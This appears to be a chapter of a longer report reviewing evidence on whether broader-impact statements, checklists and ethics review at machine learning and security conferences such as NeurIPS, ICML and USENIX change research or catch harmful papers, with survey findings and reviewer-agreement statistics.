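A reader can check a specific claim, dispute it or act on it. "This method brings risk" would be true of the imaginary model that works out where a photograph was taken, but useless. If the authors wrote instead that someone could use the model to find a person's street from a holiday photo, a newsroom or a website would know what to guard against, and the authors would know what a safeguard would have to prevent.

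OpenAI's statement shows that a NeurIPS paper can contain serious analysis of harm, but it is weak evidence that the rule works. The company had already delayed the full release of an earlier model, GPT-2, in 2019 because it feared misuse, so it might well have written about misuse without the rule. It also had staff who could spend weeks on the subject, while the authors in the survey mostly relied on their coauthors and spent less than two hours on their statements.

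Some of the vagueness came from confusion about the task. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors considered only entirely new effects, some considered only the next six months or so, and some wrote about whether others could reproduce their results. The commenter on LessWrong had predicted much the same. Ashurst and colleagues also suspect that some authors confused the requirement with the "broader impacts" section of American grant applications, where applicants usually advertise benefits.

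### The predicted benefits

Prunkl and colleagues used experience with review boards and grant applications to predict four benefits and six risks of the requirement. Ashurst also worked on that article, and she and a later team compared its predictions with the impact statements. They found evidence for two of the benefits and two of the risks, though some of that evidence is weaker than it appears.

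The first potential benefit was that researchers would anticipate harms others hadn't yet noticed, but the statements don't show this happening. Researchers know the technical weaknesses of their own methods, so they might notice risks that outsiders would miss or notice later, which could give regulators more time to prepare. However, the common themes in the statements were familiar before 2020, and nobody has searched the statements for a harm that was first identified in them.

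Prunkl and colleagues also hoped that impact statements might lead researchers to change the direction of their work, policymakers to prevent problems instead of responding to them afterward, and the public to put pressure on companies. No one has collected evidence on whether any of this has happened.

The requirement was more successful at encouraging reflection and awareness. Ashurst and colleagues point out that 90% of papers contained a statement, but researchers can comply with a rule without thinking much. It is more convincing that three-quarters of theory papers had a statement even though their authors could have opted out, and that some survey respondents said they valued having to think about impact. The benefit is modest, and the survey evidence for it is self-reported.

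The last benefit Prunkl and colleagues expected was coordination. The statements do help show which harms machine learning researchers recognise, and so which they neglect. Prunkl and colleagues also expected researchers to have more contact with other fields, as some of the nanoscience applicants had. But in the survey at most six people sought help from outside their team, and it isn't clear that any of them consulted a specialist in ethics or social science.

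### The predicted risks

Poor quality was the easiest risk to predict and the clearest to appear. Many statements were short, one-sided or about the wrong thing.

Ashurst and colleagues also see the many very short statements as a sign that authors trivialised ethics. This is less certain, because some papers really do have little to discuss beyond their contribution to mathematics, and for those an honest sentence is better than a paragraph of invented consequences. A short statement would be better evidence of trivialisation in a paper on face recognition than in one on optimisation, but the published averages don't separate the two.

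Prunkl and colleagues feared that the rule would make researchers resent ethics. The survey responses show plenty of irritation, including a complaint about "one more burden" on overworked researchers. But nobody had measured attitudes beforehand, so we can't tell whether the rule created hostility or prompted researchers to express hostility they already felt.

Another fear was that the requirement would unintentionally suggest that individual researchers can judge their impact alone, or that ethics is something to add at the end. The design made both misunderstandings easy, since most teams worked alone and the statement went in a separate section after the main text. British research funders had already scrapped a separate impact section in grant applications because they wanted applicants to build impact into the project.

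The evidence that the requirement polarised the profession is slight. Of the survey's 50 respondents, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 44% agreed, but this was a disagreement only about framing, in a small sample. There was also some backlash on social media.

The remaining risk was a false sense of security, in which readers take a reassuring statement as proof that the work is safe. Neither study tested this. Testing it would require asking readers what they concluded, and a good place to start would be formal declarations that a paper has no foreseeable consequences.

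### Why the experiment couldn't show a change in research

*NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes the previous year's effort as "an experiment in learning for the field". It was an experiment only in the everyday sense of trying something out.

The NeurIPS rule plainly got people to write about impact. According to Hecht and colleagues, computing papers had almost never mentioned harm. In 2020, nine out of ten NeurIPS papers included some discussion of impact, a jump too sudden to have come from ordinary growth in concern about AI. When NeurIPS made the discussion optional the next year, Liu and colleagues found it in only a third of papers.

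Timing was the first obstacle to the requirement having an effect on research. Authors had a little over three months between the announcement and the deadline. A few fast projects could have started in that period, but most teams would already have chosen their question and data, so the paper's text was the easiest thing to change.

A second difficulty was that the rule applied to everyone at once. Because no NeurIPS authors were exempt, a change in the kind of research at the conference could have come from the rule, the pandemic, or the public argument about AI. The organisers could have introduced the requirement in one subject area at a time and compared the areas that had it with those that didn't have it yet. They could also have assigned it at random to research groups, although researchers collaborate so much that the groups with the requirement would soon have mixed with the groups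 without it.

Even a perfect comparison group would not have shown whether the rule changed researchers' projects without a record of those projects. Ashurst et al. and Nanayakkara et al. studied the published statements, and Abuhamad and Rheault asked researchers about writing them and about their opinions of the rule. None of these studies compared early plans with finished work, or checked whether authors had dropped a dataset, added a test for bias or decided against releasing a model. If an author abandoned a harmful project because of the rule, that project would have produced no statement to study.

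The requirement also ended too soon to test whether it would affect researchers' next projects, as Hecht and colleagues had hoped. A researcher who first wrote a statement in June 2020 might have carried that lesson into a project lasting a year or more, but by March 2021 the conference had announced that it would drop the separate statement. The organisers still wanted authors to consider negative effects.

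### The decision to drop it

In March 2021, the 2021 programme chairs announced that a paper checklist would replace the compulsory section. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) still called the statements and the ethics review "a huge step forward for the community". Before making the change, they had read authors' feedback from a survey about the 2020 conference, listened to a workshop on broader impacts that December, looked at what other conferences were doing, and talked to researchers.

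The NeurIPS chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs also wanted to cover other parts of responsible research, such as reproducibility, and to make authors think about these issues while writing instead of adding a section at the end. Authors could now discuss negative effects wherever in the paper it fitted best, and the chairs tried to keep the burden on authors small.

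Under the new arrangement, any discussion of harm counted toward the page limit, which it had not done before. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impact, but Ashurst and colleagues note that authors could fill the ninth page with more results instead.

Prunkl and colleagues had suggested ways to improve the statements, including prizes for good ones, training sessions and a pool of ethics experts whom authors could consult. A second year with those additions would have shown whether the 2020 statements were poor because the idea was flawed or because it was introduced in a hurry. The chairs made their decision before Ashurst and colleagues had published their analysis of the full set of statements, and none of the chairs' stated reasons concerned whether the statements had changed anyone's research.

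## Did the checklists and statements that followed work better?

The published evidence suggests that they did not. After NeurIPS stopped requiring a statement, the share of accepted papers with one fell from about 90% to a third, and few authors who still wrote one proposed a way to reduce the harm. Later audits of papers on AI music and language model security found similar gaps. Almost all authors write a statement when a conference requires one, but what they write depends heavily on the question, and nobody has measured what they learn from answering it.

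### The NeurIPS checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the broader impact statement with a paper checklist that covers reproducibility and limitations as well as ethics. Beygelzimer and colleagues drafted it, borrowing from earlier checklists and other conferences' guidance. Two questions on NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) concerned harm. Authors had to say whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts" of their work, and whether they had read the ethics guidelines and made sure the paper conformed to them.

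NeurIPS warned in later instructions that it would reject papers without review if they lacked the checklist. But this penalty doesn't apply to authors who fill in the form and answer "no". In 2021, an author could admit to having discussed no harms and still have the paper accepted.

The wording has since changed. Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) quotes the 2023 question, which began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". The organisers were firmer in NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), where they expected submissions to discuss negative impacts and, if there were any, how to reduce them.

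NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider possible harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper within the page limit. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about harm.

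The handbook also contains a Code of Ethics, which goes further than the checklist. It has entries on safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. Under safety, authors should consider whether anyone could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", including through misuse. For most entries, NeurIPS asks authors only to consider or disclose the issue, but a few entries restrict the research itself. For example, NeurIPS does not accept work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it wants researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Authors who violate the code can lose their publication.

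### NeurIPS statements in 2021

Liu and colleagues used a program to search the papers accepted in the checklist's first year for phrases such as "societal impact" and extract the text that followed. It found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. To check for misses, the researchers read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which the program had found nothing, and none discussed societal impact. Because they read so few, the program could still have missed discussions in about a fifth of the 1,566. That would bring the true share close to half, still far below the 90% of 2020.

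The statements also became shorter, with a median of 113 words in the main text, compared with just under 140 the year before. Authors now had to fit the discussion within the page limit, which may be enough to explain the drop.

For content, Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements, 30% of the total, and developed their categories from what they read. These are some of the results:

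| What authors did | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Discussed benefits, although the conference had asked about harms | 36% |
| Warned about limits, unsuitable uses or misuse | 18% |
| Described malicious users | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce harm | 11% |
| Said that theoretical work has no effect on society | 7.8% |
| Put a way to reduce harm into practice | 2.2% |

Liu and colleagues did not apply these categories to the 2020 statements, so they can't show precisely how the content changed. The 2021 figures are still disappointing, because most of these authors had chosen to write about impact and had guidelines that asked for ways to reduce harm. If the sample is representative, fewer than 4% of all accepted papers proposed a way to reduce harm.

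Even the 2.2% (five papers) may overstate how often thinking about harm changed the research. In one of the five, the authors named the energy used to train large models as a harm and their own faster algorithm as the remedy, which looks like a restatement of the paper's technical contribution.

Authors often made somebody else responsible for addressing harms. Some told practitioners to take "care" or "caution" without saying what to be careful about. Others left the matter to future work, and still others wrote that their method shared the problems of its whole subfield and added no new ones. One team recognised that its algorithm could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them, and proposed that someone should ensure the method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts".

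Some of this is fair. A team that speeds up a standard clustering method can't fix everything people do with clustering, and the method's users know more about their own data than the team does. But if every team in a subfield leaves the problem to the subfield as a whole, no one in particular has to deal with it.

Liu and colleagues worry that writing impact statements could weaken authors' sense of responsibility. An author who writes every year that she can't control the consequences of her work may come to believe it more firmly. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has asked authors how responsible they feel before and after they write a statement.

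### ICML's ready-made sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's main conferences, did the opposite and introduced a compulsory impact statement. According to Hullman, authors had to put it in a separate section at the end of the paper that didn't count toward the page limit. In its 2026 guidance, ICML still relies on the statement and tells authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address the issue there.

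ICML also supplied two sentences for authors with little to discuss. They state that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers advised authors to think before using this text, because the statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper.

The ICML wording is worse than the sentence NeurIPS offered theorists in 2020, which said that the work had no foreseeable consequences for society. A reader could dispute that claim by naming a consequence. An author who uses the ICML text concedes that there are many consequences but names none, so the reader has nothing to check.

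There appears to be no published count of how many ICML papers use the text. Someone could make one quickly, since the wording is fixed and the papers are public. A count by subject would be much more useful than a single percentage, because the text may be a reasonable choice for a proof about convergence rates and a poor one for a paper on face recognition.

### Hullman's suggestion

Hullman, who worked on the studies of both the 2020 and 2021 NeurIPS statements, proposes that authors discuss harm in the related work section, where they compare their paper with earlier research. They would cite critical studies of similar technology and add their own thoughts only where those studies leave something out.

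She gives several reasons. Authors have little incentive to be frank about their own work, and critics have more. Few machine learning researchers have training in social questions, but all of them know how to find and cite papers. They also know roughly what happens if they miss an important citation, but they don't know how reviewers treat impact statements. And many authors write the related work section early, when they might still change something.

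A commenter on Hullman's post predicted that authors would copy the same few critical citations from each other, good or bad, and that researchers would rush to write the critique everyone has to cite. The commenter added that genuinely new work might have no critical literature to cite. The commenter also asked what evidence there was that impact statements had ever done anything but pad papers, and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them and comparing the papers' effects a year later. Hullman replied that she doubted the current exercise was useful but expected the requirements to stay.

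Hullman's proposal would probably help more with familiar harms than with those nobody has described yet. For example, researchers building a tool that works out where a photograph was taken could easily find research on stalking and location privacy, and a reviewer could check whether they had. Hullman thinks an experiment could test whether authors find the task easier and do it better this way, but nobody seems to have run one.

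### Risks named and risks reduced

Three audits cover statements in narrower fields. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, compared two music conferences with different rules. The 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) let authors add an extra page on ethics, and 37 of 133 papers (28%) included one. Six of those statements only reported approval by an institutional review board, and two others didn't discuss the ethics of the work. The remaining 29 considered possible harms, most often copyright infringement (13 statements) and musicians losing work (8).

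New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires a statement, and 49 of 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most were a single paragraph on funding, conflicts of interest and consent. Barnett and colleagues consider this formulaic, but those were the things NIME had told authors to include. Authors answered the question they were given, and it wasn't about effects on society. (Some discussed these elsewhere in the paper.)

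The team also examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had an author from industry. Thirteen contained a statement, and only two of those discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 statements at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues think the gap may reflect companies' reluctance to raise the subject, but with so few statements it could be due to chance. Some authors, however, used the space to defend themselves. One team that had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify argued in its statement that this was legal.

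For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking or defending language models. They looked for an ethics section, then checked other likely sections, then searched the text for the word "ethic". They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers. Only 37% of the 80 mentioned misuse, although it is the obvious danger of publishing an attack.

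Authors also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some who had built defences wrote that nobody could misuse them, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it. None of the 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker about a weakness before publishing it. Many had tested old models or models the researchers had trained themselves, so there was less reason to contact anyone, and some researchers may have warned a company without reporting it.

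Research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own, which security researchers build to test defences, shows the widest gap between naming a risk and dealing with it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) assessed the ethics reporting in 54 papers on such agents published from 2023 to 2026. In 57% of the papers, the authors recognised that their work was dual-use, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the system or giving defenders specific advice. By contrast, 91% described precautions that kept the experiment itself from causing damage.

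The 15% depends on a strict definition. It rises to 33% if general security advice counts, and to 70% under the most generous assumptions, which include treating every team that didn't mention releasing its code as having withheld it for safety. The audit covers only what authors reported, and a team may have kept its code private for good reasons without saying so. But authors had a strong incentive to mention any safeguard, so it's unlikely that many left one out.

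Authors who recognised the danger were more likely to offer defenders at least general advice (52%, against 9% of the others). They were also more likely to offer concrete measures (23% against 4%), but that difference could be chance in a sample this small. Writing about risk may therefore go along with acting on it, but the comparison can't show that the writing led to the action, because cautious people would do more of both.

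### Security conferences

Computer security researchers have dealt with these problems for longer, because their experiments can damage real systems. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code to Linux, the widely used operating system, without its developers' consent. A leading conference accepted their paper on the experiment in 2021, and the outcry helped persuade conferences to set up ethics committees.

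*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) studied the four leading security and privacy conferences. The study analysed 99 calls for papers, searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for ethics terms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. The conferences began mentioning ethics in their calls between 2013 and 2017. By 2024, 22.3% of papers contained an ethics term, up from almost none in the late 2000s. The terms included "review board", so the figure covers the protection of participants as well as harm to society.

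USENIX Security, one of the four, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025 and gave authors an extra page for it. Many authors missed the change, and the conference rejected more than 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because they had no ethics section.

Similar rules have since spread to computer security. Happe and Cito report that USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy both required a titled ethics section in 2026, while the other two leading security conferences required one only under certain conditions. USENIX's version is more demanding than anything NeurIPS has asked for. Authors must identify who the work affects, weigh its benefits against its harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the harms or list those that remain.

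More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics sections help them reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX in 2025 than for any other conference, and uses that reflection as a starting point for later papers. But a programme chair said of the new rule that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptographic theory, needs no long discussion of ethics. Half of those interviewed complained that conferences change their guidelines every year.

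The interviewees can't represent the whole field. People who agree to talk about ethics for an hour probably care about it more than most, and all the junior researchers had recently published at a leading conference.

### Routine answers or a minimum standard

Critics of compulsory forms expect people to learn to give whatever acceptable answer takes the least effort. One senior security researcher compared ethics sections to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Barnett and colleagues think the NeurIPS checklist has this effect. They call it "long and tedious", argue that it makes ethics look like bureaucracy, and would prefer a compulsory page with good examples to follow. Several of the security researchers, who already had a compulsory section, wanted a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, so that authors would know what to write and be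 less likely to be rejected on a formality. Each group may have been more aware of the faults in the system it knew best.

The argument for requiring a checklist or statement from everyone is that a voluntary one misses the researchers who most need it. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that the worst problems turn up in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. Those authors will never use an optional page. A doctoral student whose supervisor has no interest in ethics may also first encounter it on a submission form.

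Both arguments have some support, but for different outcomes. Requiring statements clearly gets more people to write them. About 90% of papers at NeurIPS in 2020 and 98% of the AI papers at NIME included one, compared with 33% and 28% where statements were optional. The audits also contain many routine answers, but these appeared under voluntary rules too, so the requirement can't be the only cause.

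The evidence that forms teach newcomers is much weaker. It consists mostly of interviewees' accounts of their own reflection, and the accounts of those who copied their answers were less encouraging. A conference could test the idea by having readers score statements written by the same first-time authors over several years, without knowing which came first. It could then compare these authors with first-time authors at a conference that doesn't require statements.

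For now, the wording of the question seems to matter more than whether authors have to answer it. When NIME asked about funding and consent, authors wrote about those topics. USENIX asks authors what they did about each harm, which is harder to answer with a stock phrase. Happe and Cito are still sceptical, because authors can satisfy most of the new security rules by documenting possible harms without preventing any. Most of the papers they studied predate those rules, so repeating the audit in a few years would show whether the gap had narrowed.

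Hantke and colleagues favour a compulsory section with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions about who the work affects, how it affects them, how to reduce the harm and why to proceed. They could then certify that their paper needs no further discussion. This would take a theorist a few minutes, and she would have to consider her own paper before claiming the exemption. ICML doesn't require this of authors who use its ready-made text.

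### Statements written by AI tools

There is little evidence on how many authors use a language model to write their statement. Two of the junior security researchers said they had copied text from other papers or used language models for the ethics section, and one described repeating "the same words again again again". Several interviewees expected stricter rules to encourage this. None of the audits tried to detect it.

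Conferences mostly permit authors to write with AI. Under its 2026 rules, NeurIPS lets authors use any writing tool if they take responsibility for the content, and they don't have to report help with editing. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at that year's NeurIPS in which a language model gave authors feedback on their checklists, including the question on societal impact. A tool that points out a missing harm still leaves the author to think about it, at least in principle, but one that writes the whole paragraph may not.

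AI writing also makes statements less useful as evidence about researchers. How specific a statement was used to be a fair sign of how much thought the team had given to harm. Now a language model can write a specific and sensible paragraph about stalking from the abstract of a paper on working out where photographs were taken, and the researchers may barely read it. The statements from 2020 and 2021 predate ChatGPT, so they may be the last large collections that mostly show what researchers could write unaided. Anyone who repeats the studies of those statements now and finds better writing will need another way to tell whether researchers know more, such as asking them to explain the harm in conversation.

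## Do reviewers flag the right papers, and do they agree?

Reviewers flag few papers, seldom agree on which ones, and often flag them for reasons that ethics specialists don't accept. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees read the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers then read a flagged paper, both found nothing wrong about a third of the time. Organisers have also used keyword searches to find problem papers that no reviewer had flagged.

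Most technical reviewers also write papers, so their flags are one of the few large tests of whether researchers recognise a possible harm when they read about one.

### From flag to decision

The best-documented ethics review is the one at NeurIPS 2021, which its organisers describe in Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. It had five steps:

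1. A technical reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the paper, ticked a box on the review form and chose the kind of expertise the paper needed, such as privacy or legal compliance.
2. An algorithm assigned the paper to two of the 105 ethics reviewers, who came from many disciplines and had four or five papers each.
3. The ethics reviewers posted their assessments, and the authors, technical reviewers and area chair could reply.
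4. If the problem was serious, the paper went to the chairs of the ethics review and of the conference.
5. Those chairs accepted the paper, accepted it on conditions, or rejected it.

In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). Every flagged paper went to ethics reviewers, even if it was likely to be rejected, because the organisers wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". The year before, only flagged papers with strong technical reviews had gone to ethics reviewers. Authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%), though some who didn't reply may have read the comments and used them later.

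The ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion of harms or limitations, which is a framing change. Sometimes they asked for a different dataset, further experiments or limits on who could get the code. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors address the ethical problems, and all eight eventually got in. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because the chairs thought the authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. With six more months, the authors might have been able to fix the problem.

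### Two committees, three shared flags

Only one reviewer raised the flag on 97% of flagged papers, and just eight papers at the whole conference had flags from more than one. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked at 25 cases at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and also found that usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the concern.

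Perhaps the other reviewers agreed but saw no need to tick a box that a colleague had already ticked. An experiment at NeurIPS 2021 avoids this problem. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they chose 10% of submissions at random, made a second copy of each, and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. Neither committee knew that the other existed. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under review:

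| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had picked papers at random, they would have been expected to overlap on about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882). An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. A paper that one committee flagged was about five times as likely as an average paper to be flagged by the other (13% against 2.5%).

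The agreement is still weak. The committees gave the same answer on 95.6% of papers, but that is mostly because neither flagged the great majority, and random flagging at the same rates would have produced 95.0%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by expressing agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

(95.58 − 95.03) / (100 − 95.03) ≈ 0.11

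With so few flags the figure is imprecise. One more shared paper would have raised it to 0.16.

The same committees agreed more on whether to accept a paper, with a kappa of about 0.35. But they agreed little when choosing papers to honour with a talk or other special billing. One picked 29 and the other 25, again with only three in common, for a kappa of about 0.08. Reviewers seem to be bad at agreeing on any small set of unusual papers, not just those that raise ethical concerns.

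### How often ethics reviewers disagreed

Specialists would not have settled every case. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews each. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues report imply roughly these results:

- In 39% of the papers, both ethics reviewers found an issue.
- In 35%, neither did.
- In 26%, one found an issue and the other didn't.

This works out at a kappa of about 0.5, far higher than for the technical committees. The specialists had some advantage, since they were judging papers that someone had already flagged and could discuss them. Even so, they did not agree on whether the flag was right for a quarter of these papers. In 43% of the cases where one ethics reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge an issue, the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately.

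The clearest false alarms are the papers in which neither ethics reviewer found an issue. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers they simply disliked, for example because the authors presented their results badly. Others used the flag to report plagiarism, which was a matter for the programme chairs. The organisers were largely responsible for that mistake, because the form gave plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue.

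The form caused more trouble the next year. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report that technical reviewers could explain a flag only by choosing a category, and they had not chosen one for 115 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track. Someone had to check all 115 by hand, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. In the separate track for datasets and benchmarks, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue.

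Reviewers for language technology conferences also flag the wrong papers. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, list the most common false flags in the reviewing system that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs for several of these conferences. A "huge majority" of flagged papers came with no reason, or with one such as "None". Reviewers also flagged papers for lacking an optional ethics section, or merely for using human annotators or studying a sensitive subject such as misinformation. A reviewer who flags every paper on misinformation has learned which topics worry people, but not how to judge whether a particular study is dangerous.

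### Papers that nobody flagged

Papers that reviewers should have flagged but didn't are harder to count. Late in the 2021 process, the NeurIPS organisers searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches found unflagged papers that should have had an ethics review. The 2022 organisers did the same and again found papers with clear problems.

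The use of a withdrawn dataset is about the easiest ethical problem to spot, because the reviewer only needs to recognise the dataset's name. Reviewers who miss it are unlikely to notice a harm they would have to work out for themselves. Some reviewers who didn't flag the problem may have noticed it but not cared, or not known what the flag was for. Luccioni and colleagues report that both technical and ethics reviewers complained that the flag's purpose was unclear.

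Bengio and colleagues recommend automatic searches early in the review process and better training for reviewers. Searches would make the treatment of familiar problems more consistent, but they can find only the words somebody has already put on a list. A paper on working out where a photograph was taken might contain none of those words.

A conference could estimate how many papers with ethical problems go unflagged by sending ethics reviewers a random sample of unflagged submissions, mixed with flagged ones, without telling them which are which. A sample of 200 would be enough for a rough estimate, but it would have increased the number of papers that NeurIPS ethics reviewers assessed in 2021 by 80%, from 250 to 450. No conference appears to have done this.

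### Why flagged papers fare worse

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, against 20% overall. Ethical problems cannot fully explain the lower acceptance rate. At the general rate, the conference would have accepted about 68 flagged papers instead of about 42, but its records show only one official rejection on ethical grounds.

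Reviewers tended to flag papers they already disliked, which explains part of the gap. Flagged papers may also have differed in subject. Applied work on faces or medical records attracts more ethical questions than a proof does, and may have a different acceptance rate even without the flags.

Ethical concerns could still have had an informal effect. A reviewer who was uneasy about surveillance might have given a lower score without saying why, and an author who saw the flag might have withdrawn. The two-committee experiment allows a better test. Only one of the two committees flagged each of 39 papers, so comparing their decisions on those papers would hold paper quality constant. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report that comparison, and it would not be conclusive, because the committee that flagged a paper may also have liked it less for other reasons.

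### How other conferences handle flags

Because so many flags are false alarms, a conference has to decide who should check them before ethics reviewers spend time on them, and whether weak papers should get an ethics review.

NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, reports that its technical reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) and another 13 in two smaller tracks (NAACL, 2021). The two ethics chairs removed the spurious flags, most of which had no written reason, and sent the remaining 113 papers to a committee of 38 people from 22 countries. Each paper had two ethics reviewers from outside the authors' country, so that no one would have to criticise work from their own.

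The chairs made recommendations only on the 30 papers that were not already likely to be rejected. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting 4. Other organisers made the final decisions. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the conference conditionally accepted seven papers and eventually accepted six of them. Most of the conditions concerned how the team had treated the people it studied, whether a review board had approved the work, and whether the data collection complied with websites' terms of service. These questions are about how a study was conducted and have little to do with how others might later use its results. Authors can often answer them by describing what they did.

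NAACL's programme chairs concluded that a conference is the wrong place for such judgements, because the study is already over and they felt they lacked the time and expertise to rule on data rights. They wanted institutional review boards to make most of these judgements before submission, and universities' lawyers to deal with terms of service. They are right about the timing, but American review boards are told not to consider long-range effects on society, so nobody would review those effects unless the boards' remit changed. The chairs did say that boards need educating about AI's effects on society.

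ICLR put more weight on filtering. In 2023, five programme chairs went through 190 flagged papers and passed only some to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 in detail (ICLR, 2023). Five papers received conditional acceptance. The conference prioritised papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, which saved effort, but researchers whose papers scored lower might get no ethical advice before submitting to another conference.

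One of ICLR's sorting rules kept a paper with the programme chairs if its model might have ethical biases but nobody had deployed it and it did no immediate harm. This was odd for a process meant to deal with harm, because the rule kept some future harms, which are the hardest to judge, away from the specialists.

Screening seems to reduce false alarms. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record 391 flagged papers for the 2024 conference, of which the ethics chairs thought 75 needed a full review. Among the 56 papers with a listed outcome, only one had no issue. At NeurIPS in 2021, where flagged papers went to ethics reviewers without screening, about a third had no issue. The difference is probably exaggerated, because an ACL ethics chair helped decide each outcome, and the chairs had already judged that these papers needed review.

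ACL's outcomes also show that ethics reviews have little binding force. Authors put forward only seven of the papers with serious issues for the 2024 conference, which rejected four and accepted three. In its general guidance, ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* now asks for only one ethics review per paper. This saves work, but organisers no longer find out whether a second ethics reviewer would have disagreed.

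### Do fewer flags mean better research?

NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 502 papers in 2023, or 3.8% of submissions, compared with 474 the year before, or 4.4%. Flags in the datasets track fell from 112 to 107 although submissions more than doubled. The organisers of the ethics review interpreted these trends as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

Two sources give different counts of the papers flagged in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues, who ran that year's process, counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. The later post lists 362 and 112, and doesn't explain the difference.

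| | 2022, Luccioni and colleagues | 2022, later NeurIPS count | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track: submissions | 10,411 | 10,411 | 12,345 |
| Main track: flagged | 419 | 362 | 395 |
| Of these, no area chosen | 115 | 80 | None allowed |
| Rate, all flags | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Rate, flags with an area | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Datasets track: flagged | 81 | 112 | 107 |
| Datasets track: rate | 18% | 25% | 11% |

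In the main track, the flag rate rose rather than fell between the two years, on either count, if the 2022 flags with no area of concern selected are excluded. From 2023 the form required reviewers to choose at least one area, which would have discouraged many of these flags. Some of the reviewers who left the area blank in 2022 would have chosen one if required, but 103 of the 115 papers with such flags had no apparent problem, so excluding them gives a more accurate comparison than including them.

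Flags for particular concerns also increased. The number of papers flagged rose from 47 to 122 for discrimination, bias or fairness, from 63 to 91 for privacy and security, and from 17 to 39 for legal compliance. Part of this increase also comes from the new form, which led reviewers to name concerns where they had previously left blanks. (The post's percentages for 2023 are slightly too high, apparently because the organisers divided by the 2022 total.)

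The datasets track supports the organisers better. Its rate fell sharply on either count, and Luccioni and colleagues found no empty flags there in 2022 that could explain the drop. But on their count the number of flagged papers rose from 81 to 107, and most of the 2022 flags had been false alarms. The falling rate could mean that authors had become more careful, or that reviewers had stopped flagging harmless papers. The organisers published no figure for confirmed problems in 2023 that would help show which explanation is right.

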